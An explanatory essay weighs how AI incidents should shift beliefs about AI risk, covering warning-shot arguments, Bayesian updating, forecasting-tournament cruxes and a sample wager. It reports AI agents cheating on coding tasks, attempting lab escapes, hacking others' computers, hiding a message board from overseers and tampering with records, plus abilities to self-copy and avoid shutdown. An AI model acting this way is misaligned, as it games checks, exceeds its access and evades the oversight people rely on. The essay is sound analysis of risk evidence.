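In *Will there be warning shots?*, a 2025 page on the website of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would give no warning, because an AI able to kill everyone would be too capable to make a clumsy attempt that let people shut it down. They conclude that any clear disaster people survive will almost certainly come from a much weaker system, and that people may draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies could say that the real danger was bad people all along, and that they must hurry to build an AI that can defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, the companies could say that the AI was too stupid to notice and that a smarter one would be safer.

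Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that the damage AI does will grow in step with its abilities. They write that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence won't destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to being hominids didn't travel a tenth of the way to the moon. AI systems still too weak to be dangerous may never do anything alarming enough to convince everyone.

Kapoor and Narayanan defend the opposite expectation, which they call the continuity hypothesis. They expect dangerous behaviour to become visible while the harm it does is still small, so that people have time to respond. They refer readers to *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a conversation between Cotra and Narayanan. Cotra opens it by summarising one of Narayanan's reasons for expecting gradual change, which is that systems such as self-driving cars have to fail in real conditions before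 their makers can learn from the failures, and people may be reluctant to act as guinea pigs.

Both views are consistent with AI agents failing in small, clumsy ways in 2026. Yudkowsky and Soares had already listed many such failures in 2025, including models that cheated on coding problems and models that tried to escape their servers in laboratory tests. Suppose a visible and fairly harmless break-out was 90% likely if the continuity hypothesis is right, and 75% likely if the real danger will come without warning. The July attack would then favour the continuity hypothesis by only 1.2 to 1.

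Yudkowsky and Soares made one forecast that turned out badly. They wrote that when AIs tried a little harder to escape, "it won't be news". The July attack was news around the world, and Kapoor and Narayanan call the public reaction fierce. This counts against Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism about whether people would pay attention, but it is hardly evidence about what a superintelligence would do.

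The continuity hypothesis would be wrong if AI agents caused a first serious disaster when earlier agents had shown no sign of such behaviour. Nobody wants to wait for that test, and a record of small failures so far can't replace it, because the hypothesis also covers systems that don't exist yet. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's wider argument. It argues that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies.

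An easier test is to measure how long misconduct goes unnoticed. The hypothesis gains support if people keep catching misconduct while it is minor, and loses support if investigators with better tools search old records and repeatedly find serious misconduct that everyone missed. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic searched its transcripts more widely and found nothing else as serious as the break-ins it already knew about. But OpenAI's leaders missed the agents' message board, and outside investigators nearly missed the tampering with records.

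### Charges that a view can't be refuted

Critics of the loss-of-control view often complain that nothing could refute it. If an AI misbehaves, proponents can say the fear was justified, and if it behaves well, they can say it may be hiding its aims or may not be capable enough yet.

If an incident would make a person more confident in a view about AI risk, the absence of that incident must make them less confident. This follows from the averaging rule in probability theory that Dorst calls Reflection.

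A year without an incident can lower confidence in a view only slightly, though. Suppose someone gives the loss-of-control view a 20% chance of being right, and thinks a certain kind of incident has a 5% chance of happening each year if the view is right and a 1% chance if it's wrong. An incident this year would raise the 20% to 56%. A year without one would lower it only to 19.3%, because a quiet year was very likely either way. Ten quiet years would lower it to about 14%, if the yearly chances stayed the same.

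Someone who expects misaligned AI to hide until it can win will learn even less from years without visible failures. This is consistent, but it also means they can't treat a clumsy, visible break-out as strong support for their view, unless they think break-outs would be much rarer still if AI were easy to control.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument also implies a prediction that people could check sooner. They compare AI companies unfavourably with NASA, which lost three astronauts in a fire during a launch rehearsal for Apollo 1 in 1967. Engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the fire to its probable cause, a damaged wire near a leaking coolant pipe, and to see how the pure oxygen in the cabin had made it worse. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI companies can only retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare. If companies learned to explain such failures precisely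 and prevent them from recurring, the argument would be much weaker. Anthropic took a step in that direction when it replayed its incidents and found that a misunderstanding about permission explained much of what one model did. It didn't find an equally good explanation for the more worrying model's behaviour.

Sceptics face a similar charge, that they dismiss every failure as something engineers can fix. But a sceptic who says this is predicting that the behaviour won't return after the repair. If they have said it about five failures and the behaviour returned after four of the repairs, they should be less confident that the next repair will work.

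Narayanan and Kapoor are open to this charge. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they acknowledge that many readers find their thesis "almost tautological". They also say that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone doubt them, because they expect AI to affect society slowly even if its abilities improve quickly. They apply the same standard to news that seemed to favor them. When the disappointing release of GPT-5 in 2025 won them new readers, they told those readers that it was no reason to agree with them either.

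They have also made narrower predictions that could fail. They expect that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. According to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. That test has a deadline, which most people in the dispute don't offer, but opponents could still argue over what counts as fairly general.

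Even the forecasting test needs carefully defined conditions. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey that asked superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, when AI would beat their benchmark. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the forecasting company Good Judgment objected to calling their answers "bullish". It thinks the best forecasts will come from superforecasters working with AI. Anyone testing Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction therefore has to decide first how much AI the human team may use.

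### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would noticeably change a person's view on the larger dispute. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, made an unusually thorough attempt to find cruxes about AI risk. It had already run a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. Some readers suspected that the sceptics had never properly engaged with the arguments.

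The institute responded with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify the evidence that would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It brought together 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two specialists) and 11 concerned participants (AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject). For eight weeks they read, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

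At the start, the median sceptic put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Six concerned participants had lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to governments' and the public's growing interest in AI risk, not to anything the sceptics had said. Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

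The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of which would have an answer by 2030. They made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour each on four. To compare cruxes, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much a person could expect to learn from each answer:

value of a crux = c × D(q₁, p) + (1 − c) × D(q₀, p)

Here p is the person's present probability of catastrophe, c is the chance that the crux event happens, and q₁ and q₀ are the probabilities of catastrophe they would hold if it does or doesn't happen. D measures the size of each change:

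D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

A crux scores well if it has a fair chance of changing someone's estimate by a lot. Suppose Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance and some event a 35% chance. If the event would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28% and its absence would lower it to 15.7%, the crux is worth about 2% of what she would gain by learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, which was a good score by this project's standards.

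A second measure was whether a crux would bring two people closer together. The best crux by this measure was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could make workable plans to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. The table shows how this would affect two participants, listed by pseudonym, whose expected change was typical.

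| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate at the time | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If an evaluator finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If none does by the end of 2030 | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

An alarming discovery would push Blake and Yael further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. Several uneventful years would bring them closer. Since both thought the discovery unlikely, they could expect the gap to shrink by about one percentage point, or 5% of its size.

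Blake reacted less than most sceptics. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1% if an evaluator found these abilities. That is a tenfold increase, though people often cite it as a sign of stubbornness. Evidence of the same strength would take someone from 25% to 77%. The median sceptic also thought the discovery only 1% likely, so not finding the abilities would lower their estimate only to about 0.09%. Someone at 0.1% can't expect much movement, because if they thought there was more than a one-in-ten chance of ending up at 1%, their estimate should already be higher.

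### Why the gap stayed open

The concerned group named several things that would refute them, in response to the charge that nothing could. If most people who had thought carefully about alignment agreed on a solution that should work in principle, the group's median estimate would fall from 25% to 2%. If at least three of five named researchers, including Soares, halved their own estimates, it would fall to 6%. However, the concerned group would choose the experts who judged the proposed solution, and the five researchers were specialists in AI alignment. The median sceptic would not have changed their estimate in either case.

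Sceptics likewise expected to learn most from whether other superforecasters became worried. Participants seem to have reasoned that if people they trusted changed their minds, there would be good evidence for it by then.

Even two AI disasters within three years, the second killing at least 100,000 people or causing $10 billion in damage, would raise the median sceptic's estimate only to 1.3%. The sceptics' arguments make this look less stubborn. They thought many separate things would have to go wrong before AI killed everyone, while the concerned group thought many things would have to go right for people to survive. Settling one of those things can leave most of the disagreement in place. Suppose a sceptic sees five necessary steps to extinction, each with a 25% chance. The risk of extinction is about 0.1%, and learning that one step is certain raises it only to 0.4%. Suppose a concerned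 person sees three necessary safeguards, each with a 93% chance of working. The risk is about 20%, and learning that one safeguard is certain to work lowers it only to about 14%.

Readers of the institute's summary, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, argued about who had the burden of proof. One said that people who predict a break with all of history need a longer argument than people who don't. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that it's a bad sign that the argument for AI risk failed to persuade people with excellent forecasting records.

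Much of the disagreement was about timing. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of terrible outcomes, the median sceptic gave a 30% chance that at least one would happen, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future around 2045, while the sceptics expected this around 2450. An incident in 2026 could do little to settle which date is right.

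### What has happened since

At least one of the cruxes now appears to have been met. Participants considered whether AI would by 2030 solve the Collatz conjecture, one of the remaining problems on David Hilbert's list, or one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists, and a proof made with AI settled it in November 2026. Sceptics had given such a result a 20% chance and the concerned group only 10%. But by the participants' own forecasts, it was a weak crux. The sceptics' median estimate of catastrophe would be 0.12% if AI solved one of these problems and 0.10% if it didn't, while the concerned group's would be 20% if it did and about 24% if it didn't.

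The evidence from 2026 doesn't meet the crux about self-copying AI. The July agents took over other people's computers, but they couldn't stop Hugging Face from locking them out. METR's conclusion that models could start small rogue deployments comes closer, but those deployments might not survive attempts to shut them down.

Opponents could easily disagree about whether an event has met the terms of another crux. The question was whether a developer would try to disable or destroy one of its own expensive AI systems after the system had sought power in one of several ways, including hacking on its own initiative. The July attack was certainly hacking, and OpenAI later paused the training and testing of its most capable models. A concerned participant could count the pause as disabling a system, while a sceptic could call it a pause for repairs.

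It is less clear whether forecasts of catastrophe have changed. *Introducing LEAP* describes the institute's current three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the first time the survey repeated a question from 2025, about AI's effect on society by 2040. In the next round, experts and superforecasters thought a major harmful event caused by AI was more likely than not by 2050, according to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, but that outcome is much less extreme than extinction. Participants answered by June 10, 2026, six weeks before OpenAI's announcement, so their answers can't show how the July attack affected anyone's view.

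Past accuracy doesn't yet show whom to trust either. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared forecasts from the 2022 tournament with what had happened by mid-2025, and found that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate on 38 questions. Both groups sometimes expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did. Specialists had expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and superforecasters in 2035, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025. When the tournament's 2030 questions have answers, the institute plans to check whether the most accurate forecasters hold different views on long-term risk, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

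### A sample agreement

Two opponents could write an agreement about a future incident now. Suppose they disagree about whether people will permanently lose control of AI by 2050. The findings that would best separate their explanations of an incident include whether an agent hid its conduct and whether the conduct returned after a correction, so they might settle on these terms:

- **Event:** a publicly available model hides serious misconduct from its human supervisors, against clear instructions, and does so again in new tasks after its developer has announced a fix.
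- **Investigator:** a team with equal numbers of members chosen by each side, plus a chair acceptable to both.
- **Deadline:** December 31, 2028.
- **Search:** the team tests a leading model from each of three companies every year. If a company refuses access, the team reports that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

The last term matters because finding nothing means very little if nobody has looked. Each side then writes down its forecasts. In this invented example, the loss-of-control side thinks the event is 60% likely if people will lose control of AI and 30% likely if they won't. The normal-technology side gives 50% and 10% for the same two cases.

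| | Loss-of-control side | Normal-technology side |
|---|---|---|
| Present chance of permanent loss of control by 2050 | 40% | 2% |
| Chance that the team finds the event by the deadline | 42% | 11% |
| Promised view if it does | 57% | 9% |
| Promised view if it searches and doesn't | 28% | 1% |

The last two rows follow from Bayes' rule, so neither side can claim that both results would make it more confident. As with Blake and Yael, finding the event would widen the gap, from 38 percentage points to 48, even though the normal-technology side's probability would more than quadruple. Finding nothing would narrow the gap by more than ten points. Whatever the result, neither side could later say it meant nothing. They could also agree on what to do, for instance by promising to support compulsory outside investigations if the event occurs. That promise might be more useful than the change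 of view, since it doesn't require them to reach the same probability.

### What an agreement can't fix

People may not change their views in the way they said they would. Participants in the 2023 project estimated the chance of catastrophe if two AI disasters happened. The concerned group's median estimate was 37% when participants spent about ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour. The second figure was lower than the same group's estimate without any disasters. Concerned participants also tended to say that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, but several later lowered their estimates because governments had started taking notice.

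Opponents may also agree on a test because it is easy to judge, even if it has little bearing on their main dispute. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a study from an adversarial collaboration about consciousness, warns that looking for a test on which every theory makes a prediction can lead researchers to test a side issue. A test of present AI agents has this weakness if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the real danger will come only from much more capable AI.

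Scientists who have tried adversarial collaborations seldom report a clear victory. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants said that the collaboration had changed somebody's beliefs, 24% said it hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of the last group had learned when their own idea held and when their opponent's did, which is still useful.

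Finally, people who agree about probabilities can still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. One sceptic in the 2023 project said that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". Another person could agree with the 1% estimate and still want companies to keep developing AI, because they expect it to cure diseases that will otherwise kill people they love.
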